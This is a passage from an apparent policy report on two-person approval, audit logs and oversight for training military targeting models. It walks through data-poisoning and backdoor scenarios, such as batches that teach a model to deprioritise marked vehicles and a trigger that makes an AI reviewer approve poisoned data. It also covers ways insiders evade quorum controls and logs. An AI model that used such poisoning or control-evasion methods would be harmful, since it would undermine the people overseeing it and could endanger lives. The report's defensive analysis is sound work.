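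A harmful change can also get through when every approver is right about what they saw. One batch might teach the model to call vehicles with the painted marking support vehicles, and a later batch might teach it to rank support vehicles last. Together, the two batches could teach it to rank the marked vehicles last. If the software draws new approvers for each batch, as it should to prevent collusion, two different pairs could each approve a batch that looks reasonable on its own. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI chips, in which an attacker steals data by combining operations that are individually authorised. The contractor could reduce the risk by having the data reviewer who signs the job file read all the changes since the last run together.

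Enforcing consent is still worthwhile because it means at least three people must take part in something one person could otherwise do in secret. It also gives investigators a short list of names, and approvers cannot plausibly deny what they signed unless someone stole their keys.

### The government's existing controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already publishes rules of this kind in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue from which federal agencies choose protections for their computer systems. Four of its controls are directly relevant, and the right-hand column shows how a contractor could apply them.

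| Control | What it requires | Use in a training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Two authorised people approve before a chosen command runs | Starting a run or exporting weights |
| AC-5, separation of duties | The organisation lists duties that different people must hold, and sets access rights to match | Keeping authors, approvers and administrators apart |
| CM-5(4), dual authorisation for changes | Two qualified people approve and implement changes to chosen parts of a system | Merging data or editing a system prompt |
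| AU-9(5), dual authorisation for audit records | Two people authorise moving or deleting chosen records | Protecting the log of approvals |

Each control leaves a blank for the organisation to fill in. A contractor could therefore comply with AC-3(2) by requiring two people to delete a backup, while still letting one engineer decide what its models learn. The Department of Defense could close this gap by filling in the blanks in its contracts.

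CM-5(4) has the strictest requirements for approvers. NIST expects both to have the expertise to judge whether a proposed change correctly implements an approved one. This is a narrower task than judging whether the change is wise. Two approvers could confirm that the 300 examples match an approved plan to add 300 examples about a marking without asking whether the plan made sense.

Another control, CM-3(1), describes software that records each proposed change, notifies the approvers, highlights overdue requests and blocks the change until the approvals arrive. Without such software, an engineer would have to chase busy approvers, who might sign just to get rid of the request.

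NIST publishes baselines, which are standard packages of controls for systems of low, moderate or high importance. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a commercial copy of the catalogue, lists separation of duties in the moderate and high baselines. No baseline includes any of the three dual-authorisation controls, so an agency has to choose to add them. NIST last revised the catalogue in August 2025, and none of the four controls appears in its summary of the changes.

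### Security levels for weights

AI developers more often describe their security using a scale from the research organisation RAND. In a 2024 report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined its five levels by the attackers a system can withstand. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 is meant to cope with criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 might stop a leading state that had made the theft a top priority. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by one co-author's company, Irregular, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights.

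The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3. Developers don't publish their levels, so outsiders can't check this. If the guess was right, many of them could not yet reliably stop an insider from stealing a model.

The levels also measure protection against theft, while the 300 examples are an integrity problem. Banerjee and Aarne point out that nobody has produced an equivalent scale for tampering. A developer could protect its weights at level 4 and still let one engineer edit the training data.

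Developers' public statements show the same emphasis. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two parties to authorise access to model weights, which makes theft harder but does not control what goes into the training set. The same month, xAI promised to stop employees from editing Grok's prompt without review, which addresses tampering, but only with the prompt.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard of March 2026 recommends dual authorisation for operations on the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. At least one of the two people must come from the most heavily vetted group of staff. A developer can enforce this either by splitting a key or through software that collects approvals. The draft covers integrity as well as theft, and its authors lead a task force that wants developers to be able to reach security level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements include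 OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but contributors do not necessarily endorse the draft, and it does not show what their companies do today.

Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorisation especially important because private companies cannot vet their staff as thoroughly as governments can. That reasoning applies strongly to a company that supplies a military contractor with its base model, because the supplier's engineers may have no security clearances.

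Requiring a quorum cannot protect all valuable knowledge. In a later report, RAND extended its scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, and found these much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. Similarly, a contractor can require two signatures to change a data filter's settings, but an engineer who remembers what the filter misses can use that knowledge without anyone's approval.

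### Administrators who can change the rule

The scheduler checks signatures against a policy file that lists the approvers, their roles and the number of signatures required. An administrator who can edit that file can lower the number from three to one, approve a job and change the number back. The contractor should therefore require signatures on the policy file too, so that the scheduler accepts a new version only with valid signatures from the largest quorum that the old version required.

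A less obvious attack is to invent approvers without changing the rule. In the earlier example, with two corrupt people on a list of 40, a harmful change had a 1 in 780 chance of going to both of them. If the administrator who issues smart cards could add ten fake approvers to the list, the chance that both chosen approvers were fake would be about 1 in 27. So enrolling an approver also needs two people, one of whom should check the newcomer's identity in person.

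NIST's catalogue includes a stricter option called mandatory access control, which prevents the people it covers from passing on their privileges or changing the access rules. NIST also advises that the people who administer access should not administer the audit records. An administrator who weakened the policy then could not also erase the evidence.

Somebody could still replace the scheduler with a version that ignores the policy. The usual defence is for each computer to check its software's signature at startup, using a key fixed in the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to run only signed code too, and to prove to other machines what they are running. Commercial chips don't yet fully provide this. The memory isolation and code checks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs are not designed to resist an attacker who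 can physically reach the chip. For now, a force has to trust the few people who can enter the machine room, which is a good reason to admit them only in pairs.

Old approvals are also a risk, because a signature remains mathematically valid after its owner has been dismissed. The scheduler should check that every signer is still on the list of approvers when the job starts, and approvals should expire after a week or two. Otherwise an engineer could collect signatures and use them after the approvers had left.

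### Emergencies

NIST warns that dual authorisation can be dangerous when public safety requires an immediate response. Its catalogue also allows an audited override, a recorded bypass of the normal access rules, when lives or critical missions are at risk.

Training rarely needs an emergency exception to the approval rule, because a run takes hours or days and waiting for a second signature adds little delay. Stopping a model that has started to rank ambulances as targets may be urgent. A force could let any one keyholder suspend a model or return to the previous approved version, but require the full quorum to install anything new. A corrupt keyholder could abuse this power by restoring a version that might not recognise launchers the enemy has since repainted. The suspension should therefore expire after a day or so unless others confirm it, and the keyholders should be able to mark old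 versions as unfit to restore.

An emergency could still require a new model within hours, for example if every older version had the same fault. The force might then accept two release signatures instead of three, for one named unit and for 72 hours, after which the machines would return to the last fully approved model. This two-signature exception should be a rule in the signed policy rather than a master password in a safe, because whoever opened the safe could approve anything. With a 3-of-5 rule, the exception should seldom be needed. Under the table's assumptions, a contractor that released a model every week would have too few keyholders available about once every two years.

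### Shared accounts and software agents

Quorum software counts keys, so it can ensure that several people have approved an action only if each person has exactly one key. NIST lets an organisation permit shared accounts under conditions the organisation sets, but warns that they weaken accountability. Accounts used for approvals should never be shared. If a team keeps two approvers' cards in one drawer with the PINs on a note, anyone who opens the drawer can give both approvals.

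The merging program, the scheduler and the training service also need keys, because they sign or check statements automatically. Anyone who controls one of these programs can use its key, so each key should be valid only for the kind of statement its program makes. An engineer who took over the merging program then could not use it to approve a training run.

AI agents make this problem worse because they can do both the engineer's work and the approver's. A busy approver might let an agent read the batches and sign on their behalf. If the engineer's agent wrote the 300 examples and the approvers' agents signed them, no person would have consented to them. The contractor should let agents propose changes and comment on them, but accept an approval only when a person has touched a physical token. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models as a kind of insider threat, but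 their first draft contains no measures specific to such models.

A touch on a token doesn't guarantee that the approver saw the right file. The token signs a fingerprint, which people can't read, so the approver relies on the screen to show which examples it stands for. Malicious software on the approver's laptop could display 300 harmless examples while submitting the fingerprint of the engineer's examples. Approvers should read batches on machines that the engineers do not administer, and ideally the two approvers would use different viewing software.

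### Fast experiments

Researchers may start dozens of small experimental runs a day, and they would soon abandon or evade a system that required several signatures for each. Thiergart and colleagues deal with this by dividing the network. Sensitive weights stay in enclaves, isolated areas where only tested, signed code runs and nobody can write code interactively. Outside the enclaves, researchers and AI systems can run unreviewed code in confined environments with few privileges.

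A military contractor could use a similar boundary for integrity. Engineers would train models in an experimental area without approvals, but the hardware module would never sign the resulting weights, so no machine in the field would load them. When an experiment succeeded, the engineer would submit its data and settings as a normal job and retrain the model in the controlled pipeline. If one experiment in 60 got that far, the repeats would add less than 2 per cent to the computing bill. The engineer could test the 300 examples in the experimental area for months, but would need the approvers' consent to use them in the controlled pipeline.

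The two purposes conflict when the base model is secret. Fine-tuning requires direct access to the weights, so under the draft standard even experimental runs would have to use signed code inside an enclave. A contractor could run most experiments on a smaller or openly available model, but results from a small model may not hold for the real one.

A commander who sees an experimental model find launchers twice as fast may also ask to use it in the next exercise before anyone has approved it. An engineer could then bring it to the headquarters on a laptop. The signature check protects only the machines that perform it, so the force would also have to forbid its units to use target rankings from any other machine.

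## Why do two-person checks become rubber stamps?

Software can block a training run until two people have signed for it, but their signatures don't show that either of them read anything. In several well-documented military cases, the people responsible for checking had, without any plot, stopped doing it.

### Six warheads under one wing

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without anyone involved knowing they were on board. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles between the bases, and the squadron at Minot was meant to remove the warheads first. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel that advises the Department of Defense, traces the mistake to a late change of plan, when the squadron swapped one set of six missiles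 for another. The swap appeared in the movement plan but not in the documents that crews worked from, so the crews collected a set that still had its warheads.

Four groups were supposed to check the missiles before take-off:

- The breakout crew, which opened the store, did not properly verify the weapons inside.
- The convoy crew, which towed the missiles to the aircraft, did not inspect them.
- The crew chief accepted the load without the required check.
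- The bomber's navigator inspected the missiles under the right wing, which had no warheads, but not those under the left.

The details about the convoy crew and the navigator come from *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, published by DVIDS, the military's own media service. The missiles then stood at Barksdale for nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, until the crew that came to unload them followed the procedure and found the warheads.

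The Defense Science Board blamed shortcuts that had built up over years without senior approval. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but crews had got used to hitching up the tow vehicle during the check. Some crews didn't think "verify" on their checklists meant physically looking. The Air Force had also dropped signed handovers, in which each crew matched serial numbers, for bomber weapons but not for land-based missiles.

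Inspectors had missed all of this. General Larry Welch, who led the inquiry, told senators that the scope of nuclear inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

Having four checks in a row may have made each one easier to skip, since every crew after the first could assume that somebody had already looked. A training pipeline avoids part of this problem because software can compare a file's fingerprint the same way every time. But no software can read the examples and work out what they teach, which is the equivalent of looking inside the missile.

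### Sharing the answers at Malmstrom

Missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana took a monthly knowledge test with a pass mark of 90 per cent, according to Raatz (2014), an Air Force public affairs writer. Investigators looking into alleged drug use found test material on officers' phones, and the inquiry that followed implicated about half of the base's roughly 200 launch officers in cheating, as Stars and Stripes' *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* reported in 2014. The cheating lasted from November 2011 to November 2013, according to PBS.

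The final investigation found that 79 officers had behaved unacceptably. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 71 had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without getting it, and five had known about the cheating and not reported it. Those five had not cheated, but they had failed to report a wrong act, which the two-person concept requires of every partner.

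The Air Force fired nine commanders, none of whom had taken part. The investigators' report, quoted in the Observer-Reporter newspaper, found that leaders had pressed young officers for high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for those who might fall short.

A contractor that tests its data reviewers on batches with hidden corrupted examples could have the same problem. If managers expect perfect scores and every reviewer gets the same batch, somebody will share the answers. Giving each reviewer a different batch would make this harder. The pass mark should also allow for honest misses, because even a good reviewer will not find every corrupted example.

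### Three signatures for a meeting that never happened

The US Army has a control similar to joint approval. Officers must counsel each person they manage at the start of the rating period and every quarter after that. The person counselled, the manager and the manager's superior all sign or initial a form to confirm it. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study for the Army War College, found that the quarterly sessions hardly ever took place. Officers made up the dates, avoiding weekends, and all three people signed.

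Wong and Gerras think the cause is an impossible workload rather than bad character. A 2002 study they cite found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Reporting the shortfall was seldom a real option, so officers reported that all the training was done. In one case, the smartest member of a nine-man squad took an online course nine times to get a certificate for each man. Headquarters staff knew the figures they received were unreliable because many of them had sent in similar figures themselves.

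Wong and Gerras argue that people who sign false statements often enough stop seeing them as lies. They also think signing falsely on a screen is easier than lying to a superior's face, so digital signatures may not make approvers more honest. Their evidence comes from discussions with scores of officers and some civilians rather than a survey, so it can't show how common false signing is. But the officers had little to gain by admitting to it, which makes their accounts more believable.

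### What happens when two nurses check a dose

Better measurements come from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain drug doses. In an independent check, each nurse verifies the dose without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by reading out the dose and asking whether it looks right.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports on observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses checked independently for only 36 of them (1 per cent). For 92.5 per cent, the check was primed, meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other's check. Mandatory double checks were not significantly associated with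 fewer errors, although each took an average of 6.4 minutes.

When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower. This may be because people check better when they see a reason to, or because careful nurses are more likely to ask for a second check.

Independent checks have done better in simulations. The patient-safety organisation ECRI summarises a 2018 trial in which nurses treated a simulated patient with sepsis while researchers planted errors. Nurses working alone caught a wrong dose 9 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for pairs. For a wrong vial, the rates were 54 and 100 per cent.

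*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a simulation in which nurses were 10 per cent less likely to spot planted errors when they worked in pairs than when they checked alone. Westbrook attributes this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. A pair can still catch more errors than one person even if each member makes less effort, and independent double checks did help experienced nurses, though not those with less than five years' experience.

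Westbrook is campaigning to end mandatory double checks, so she is not neutral. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* was more cautious. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient, partly because most studies had not established whether the checks were independent.

### Reviewers with twice the work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI, and they roughly did, measured in code changes merged per engineer. The total number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much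 to do.

The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. On those figures, the number of changes that received no written comment from anyone roughly quadrupled.

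An approval without a comment does not prove that the reviewer failed to read the change, since a sound change may need no comment. Engineers also did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. That is reassuring about ordinary bugs, which people tend to notice, but a backdoor that nobody has triggered would not lead anyone to reverse a change.

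### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of every 100 bad changes. A second reviewer who is equally good and works independently will catch 60 per cent of the remaining 40, or 24 more, for a total of 84. But if the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision 80 per cent of the time, they examine only 8 of those 40 and catch about 5, for a total of about 65.

The table shows other rates of copying. Its last column assumes that each reviewer catches a tenth less, or 54 per cent, because somebody else is also checking, as happened with the nurses.

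| How often the second reviewer copies the first | Caught if each reviewer finds 60 per cent | Caught if each reviewer finds 54 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 84 per cent | 79 per cent |
| Half the time | 72 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 80 per cent of the time | 65 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Always | 60 per cent | 54 per cent |

If the second reviewer copies the first 80 per cent of the time and reviewers slacken a little, the pair catches slightly less than one reviewer who knows that nobody else will look. The same rate of copying would raise the earlier estimate of how often two honest approvers both sign a well-disguised batch from 9 per cent to about 26 per cent.

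Rank is one reason a second reviewer may copy the first. To object after a colonel has visibly signed, a captain must be willing to suggest that the colonel missed something, even if nobody has ordered the captain to approve. Reviewers also go easy on people they have no reason to fear. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most changes people made with AI help closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

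Bad changes are also rare. Psychologists have found that people searching for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. With 40 approvers and 1,040 controlled changes a year, as in the earlier example, each approver does 52 reviews annually. If two of the year's changes were malicious, an approver would see one about once every ten years, and it would be hard to stay suspicious for that long.

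Approving is also easier than refusing. A refusal immediately annoys the author of the change and may delay a release, whereas a wrongly approved backdoor may never be discovered, and if it is, the approver shares responsibility with the other person who signed. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* found that nurses' reasons for skipping checks include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. The same reasons would be familiar to an approver on a busy military programme.

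### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Blind second reviews**, in which neither approver sees the other's verdict until both have given one, have the best support. The children's hospital shows that writing "independent" into a policy achieves almost nothing, and nurses told Westbrook's team that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. They are easier to do for training data, because the two approvers don't have to be in the same place, they usually have days rather than minutes, and the software that collects their signatures can hide each approver's verdict from the other.

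Two approvers who have never spoken may still make the same mistake if they both see the engineer's description. An engineer might, for example, label 300 examples "corrections for ambulance markings", and that label can influence how both approvers read them. Approvers should therefore read the examples and write down what they seem to teach before they see the stated purpose.

A specific question also works better than a box marked "approved". In another simulation that ECRI summarises, nurses caught 15 per cent of wrong-patient errors when they used a checklist, and 80 per cent when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity. For the 300 examples, the form could include the questions "Who marked these?" and "How do you know?" An approver could still invent an answer, but investigators could later show that it was false.

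**Planted test changes** are deliberately bad changes that somebody outside the team submits to see whether approvers catch them. They make bad changes less rare, and they can be used to measure how often the second approver copies the first. A contractor that planted one a week would add 5 per cent to its review work. If two approvers each caught 60 per cent and worked independently, they would stop about 44 of the 52 planted in a year. If the second copied the first 80 per cent of the time, they would stop about 34, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Each approver would see only two or three planted changes a year, so the results would be a much better measure of the system than of any individual.

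The hospital simulations used planted errors to measure checking, not to improve it, so the evidence that planted errors keep people alert is indirect. The merging software would have to discard a planted change even if everyone approved it. Somebody outside the team should also record the change's fingerprint beforehand, or a dishonest engineer whose batch was caught could claim that it had been a test.

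Comprehension audits could show whether approvers understood what they signed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors select pieces of work at AI companies and question the people responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff could not use AI to answer, and a failure would pause any release that depended on the work. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it would take 90 audits for the same chance.

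Auditors could ask approvers the same questions a week after they sign. No leading AI company seems to have made such audits a condition of release, so their effect there is unknown. However, Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Bodkin and colleagues also want failed audits kept out of performance reviews, so that the pressure falls on the project and staff have less reason to hide what they don't know.

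**Published refusal rates** have the weakest support, since none of these studies tested them. A programme whose approvers had refused nothing in 1,040 changes would warrant an inspection, but an individual approver's rate means little. If 5 per cent of changes were bad and an approver caught 60 per cent of those, there would be a one-in-five chance of no refusals in 52 reviews. People can also manipulate the rate by rejecting a few trivial changes, which would be easy for officers who already invent counselling dates.

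Requiring two-person checks on fewer changes would address the overload that Wong and Gerras describe, and they too recommend cutting requirements. According to Westbrook, a paediatric intensive care unit in the United States stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs and saw no rise in errors or deaths in a 40-month study of 4,417 children. The study relied on staff to report errors, so it would miss those nobody noticed. The case for cutting checks in training pipelines is still strong, provided that the contractor sorts changes by what they could affect. The hours saved should go into longer reviews rather than a smaller team.

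### Can an AI be the second reviewer?

The software company in the 2026 study handled its extra work mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of changes they checked rose from 19 per cent before the mandate to 84 per cent by the end, and late in the study the company automatically approved some changes after an AI review. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who said staff had no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had written.

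An AI reviewer can read every change, including the 180 a week that no person at the contractor would look at, and it doesn't get tired. But it should not count as the second person, because no second human would have consented to the change. For the same reason, an approver's software agent should not sign. Nobody can discipline an AI reviewer or call it to testify, and it can miss poisoned examples, as the AI judge in the earlier experiment did.

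The check is even weaker if the AI reviewer shares a base model with the system under review. The two are likely to have the same blind spots, so the reviewer may overlook exactly the examples that would corrupt the other model. If somebody planted a backdoor in the base model with the painted marking as its trigger, the reviewer would see the trigger 300 times in the engineer's batch, and the trigger could make it approve the batch. A reviewer built by a different company on a different base model would be less exposed to these risks.

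Copying also weakens a check that pairs a person with an AI reviewer. If each caught 60 per cent of bad changes and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 84 per cent, provided the person reached a verdict independently. If a busy approver read the AI's opinion first and followed it 80 per cent of the time, the total would fall to about 65 per cent. The software should therefore withhold the AI's opinion until both human approvers have recorded their own. If the AI then objects to something they both accepted, they should have to answer the objection in writing before the batch can go ahead.

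## What records would let inspectors and legislators check later?

Suppose an intelligence officer notices that for two years a targeting model has not ranked any launcher with a certain painted marking near the top. An inspector would have to find out which version of the model learned this, from which examples, and who approved them. The engineer may have left, and the approvers may not remember one batch among hundreds, so the inspector would have to rely on records the contractor made at the time, and on nobody having altered them since.

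### What one entry should hold

The contractor should make an entry for every proposed change, including those the approvers refuse. The table shows what the entry for the 300 examples would contain.

| Item | Entry for the 300 examples | What an inspector could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data fingerprints | The batch, and the whole set of 20,300 | Confirm that an archived file is the one the approvers read |
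| Code version | The training code and the data filter in use that day | Run the same filter again on the batch |
| Settings | The base model, the number of passes through the data, the starting value for random numbers | Repeat the training |
| Approvals | Names, roles and times | Question the people who signed |
| Test results | Every scenario and the model's raw answers | See that no scenario included the marking |
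| Stated purpose | "Corrections for ambulance markings" | Compare the claim with the examples |
| Refusals | Who rejected an earlier version, and why | See whether the engineer tried again with other approvers |

When an approver refuses a change, their written objection may be an inspector's best lead. But refusals are the easiest records to lose, because a system that stores only merged changes doesn't keep them.

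A fingerprint can confirm that a file is genuine but cannot recreate a deleted one, so the contractor also has to keep the files themselves. At 500 words each, 20,300 examples take up about 60 megabytes, less than a few minutes of video. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes, so a year of weekly versions would fit on one large hard disk.

### How a chain shows tampering

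An administrator can edit an ordinary log file. Banerjee and Aarne ask for tamper-proof logging, but nobody can stop the owner of a computer from changing a file on it. A hash chain is a more realistic goal because it makes changes detectable. Software calculates each entry's fingerprint, or hash, from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint.

In a toy version, each entry has a code number that depends on its text. Multiplying the previous entry's fingerprint by 7, adding the code number and keeping the last two digits gives the new entry's fingerprint.

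| Entry | Code number | Sum | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The engineer proposes 300 examples | 31 | 0 × 7 + 31 = 31 | 31 |
| 2. Two approvers refuse, as nobody can say whose marking it is | 52 | 31 × 7 + 52 = 269 | 69 |
| 3. The engineer proposes the batch again | 41 | 69 × 7 + 41 = 524 | 24 |
| 4. Two other approvers accept it | 64 | 24 × 7 + 64 = 232 | 32 |

Suppose a manager wants to hide the refusal and rewrites entry 2 as "returned for a formatting error", which has the code number 57. The sum is now 274, so the fingerprint should be 74, but the log still has 69. Anyone who repeats the sum will notice. If the manager changes 69 to 74, entry 3 no longer fits, because 74 × 7 + 41 is 559, which gives 59, not 24. Correcting that too changes the final fingerprint to 77. The rewritten log is then consistent, and only someone who kept the old final fingerprint, 32, can tell that it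 has changed.

The manager could easily cheat the toy rule by finding a lie whose code number also ends in 52. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64-character fingerprints, and nobody has publicly shown two different texts with the same one.

The protection therefore depends on who keeps the final fingerprint. If the programme keeps the only copy, the manager can change it too. The contractor should send the latest fingerprint every day to a body that neither it nor the programme controls, such as a congressional audit office. The recipient would not need access to the programme's compartment, because the 64-character fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the entries.

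A fingerprint held by an outside body also reveals whether a manager has deleted the newest entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. But if somebody destroys the whole log, the fingerprint proves only that a log existed. An outside body should therefore also hold a full copy of the log. If the programme is secret, the copy should be encrypted with a key that the programme cannot withhold.

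### Trees and shared logs

To check a chain, an inspector has to read every entry and recalculate its fingerprint. A hash tree avoids this. Software combines the fingerprints of the entries in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until a single fingerprint, the root, is left.

In the four-entry example, an inspector could confirm that the refusal is in the log using only the fingerprint of entry 1 and the combined fingerprint of entries 3 and 4. The inspector would combine these with the refusal in the right order and compare the result with the root. A contractor that logged 200 changes a week would have 10,400 entries after a year, and checking one of them would take 14 fingerprints. A legislator with access to one programme could therefore verify its entries without seeing other programmes' entries.

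Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has required new website certificates, the digital documents used to verify a site's identity, to appear in public transparency logs. Website owners can check these logs for certificates somebody has obtained in their name. A force could not publish its training log, but several bodies could hold it jointly. They would have to compare roots regularly, because a dishonest operator could otherwise show one version to the inspector general and another to Congress.

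A shared log can still be incomplete or contain false entries. If the engineer enters a false purpose, the chain preserves it. Omissions are easier to prevent, because machines in the field could reject any model without proof that its approvals are in the log, just as they would reject one without enough signatures.

### Signed files and repeated training

SLSA, one of the software industry's standards for recording where a program came from, has the build system produce a signed statement of the source code and build process it used. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a similar tool for models in April 2025. It lists the fingerprint of every file in a model and signs the list, so a buyer can tell if somebody has swapped the weights.

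These standards are cheap to adopt, and a defence contract could require them now. But a contractor's signature on a statement about training data doesn't prove that the statement is complete, because an engineer with enough access could train on extra examples and sign a list that leaves them out.

Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning in 2021 to close this gap. The trainer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used between them. An auditor loads one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next one, and compares the result with that copy.

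Storage is the first problem, and it is much worse for base models than for fine-tuning. For an auditor to resume training from a saved copy of the model, the copy must include the training program's running averages as well as the weights. That takes about 12 bytes per weight, or 840 gigabytes for 70 billion weights. Fine-tuning on 20,300 examples, with three passes in batches of 16, takes about 3,800 steps. Saving a copy every 100 steps would produce 38 copies totaling 32 terabytes, which would fit on a few large disks. At the same interval, a base model with a trillion weights and 500,000 training steps would need 5,000 copies of 12 terabytes each, or 60 petabytes.

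The auditor also has to decide how much of the training to repeat. The engineer's 300 examples would fill only about 56 steps, so they would fit between two saved copies. An auditor who repeated 5 of the 38 stretches between saved copies, chosen at random, would miss the examples 87 per cent of the time. Repeating all 38 would take as much computing as the original run, which a contractor could manage for fine-tuning but hardly for a base model.

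The second problem is that training runs do not repeat exactly, because computers round each result, which makes a total depend on the order of the sums. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Training processors do many sums at once and may finish them in a different order each time.

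The auditor therefore has to accept small differences, which leaves some room for cheating. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues forged records that passed a proof-of-learning check, using less computing than honest training would have taken. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh suggested in 2024 that the trainer work at higher precision and record its rounding decisions, so that an auditor could repeat them and get exactly the same weights. This takes extra computing and storage, but it is worth trying on fine-tuning runs for targeting models, because those runs are short and a hidden change could kill people.

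Even an exact match would not expose the 300 examples if two careless approvers had signed them.

### Who may read the log

The Department of Defense's inspector general has the right to see the department's records and can subpoena documents from contractors. But the defence secretary can stop the inspector general's audits and investigations in some areas if the secretary judges that necessary to protect national security. These areas include sensitive operational plans, intelligence, and other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. An audit of how a targeting model learned its rankings would very probably fall into one of them.

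The secretary cannot stop an audit in secret. The inspector general has 30 days to tell the responsible committees of Congress, and the secretary then has another 30 days to give them the reasons. The committees would learn that the secretary had stopped an audit, but not what it would have found.

A president can also remove the inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Department of Defense. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of the dismissed officials sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled the dismissals unlawful. She did not reinstate the eight, partly because the president could have given notice and removed them again 30 days later.

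The notice rule therefore does little to protect an inspector general from dismissal, but the 30 days could help preserve evidence by giving the inspector general time to finish interviews and brief Congress. Storch did not get that time, which is another reason to keep a copy of the log outside the department from the start.

GAO works for Congress, so the president cannot simply dismiss its head. It can see secret material. For its April 2026 study of AI purchases, GAO reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the Department of Defense and chose four to examine closely. That study took 18 months, longer than many models stay in service. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but the law exempts some intelligence activities, and the president can block a suit by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations.

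Congressional committees can subpoena records, but normally only if the majority agrees. Forethought expects more oversight when the president's opponents control Congress, as they will from January 2027. Legislators often learn about secret programmes from classified briefings, in which the briefer decides what to mention. For the most closely held programmes, the secretary may limit reporting to the chair and senior minority member of each of the four defence committees, eight people in all. Any of the eight who had the log's daily fingerprints could at least check whether the records they were shown were the originals.

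Legislators can also ask contractors directly. But in late November 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks about their government work, according to a summary beside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The order may have innocent uses, such as protecting secrets. But if a committee suspected that the president had ordered a change to a model's obedience, the White House would learn of the request before the committee saw any records.

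### What Congress has asked for

Congress has passed some rules on securing and assessing military AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), named after the annual defence authorisation act, describes them in detail. Two sections of the act for fiscal year 2026 are relevant to training records.

Section 1513 requires the department to develop a security framework for AI systems that covers insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and to apply it to contractors. The department must weigh those protections against how much they might slow AI development. Section 1533 requires a standard way of assessing the department's models, including their development documentation, by June 2027, and assessments of all major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting model with 60 users might not be assessed.

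As Basumallik and colleagues describe them, neither section requires a log of individual training changes. But the department could require one without a new law by defining "development documentation" to include it.

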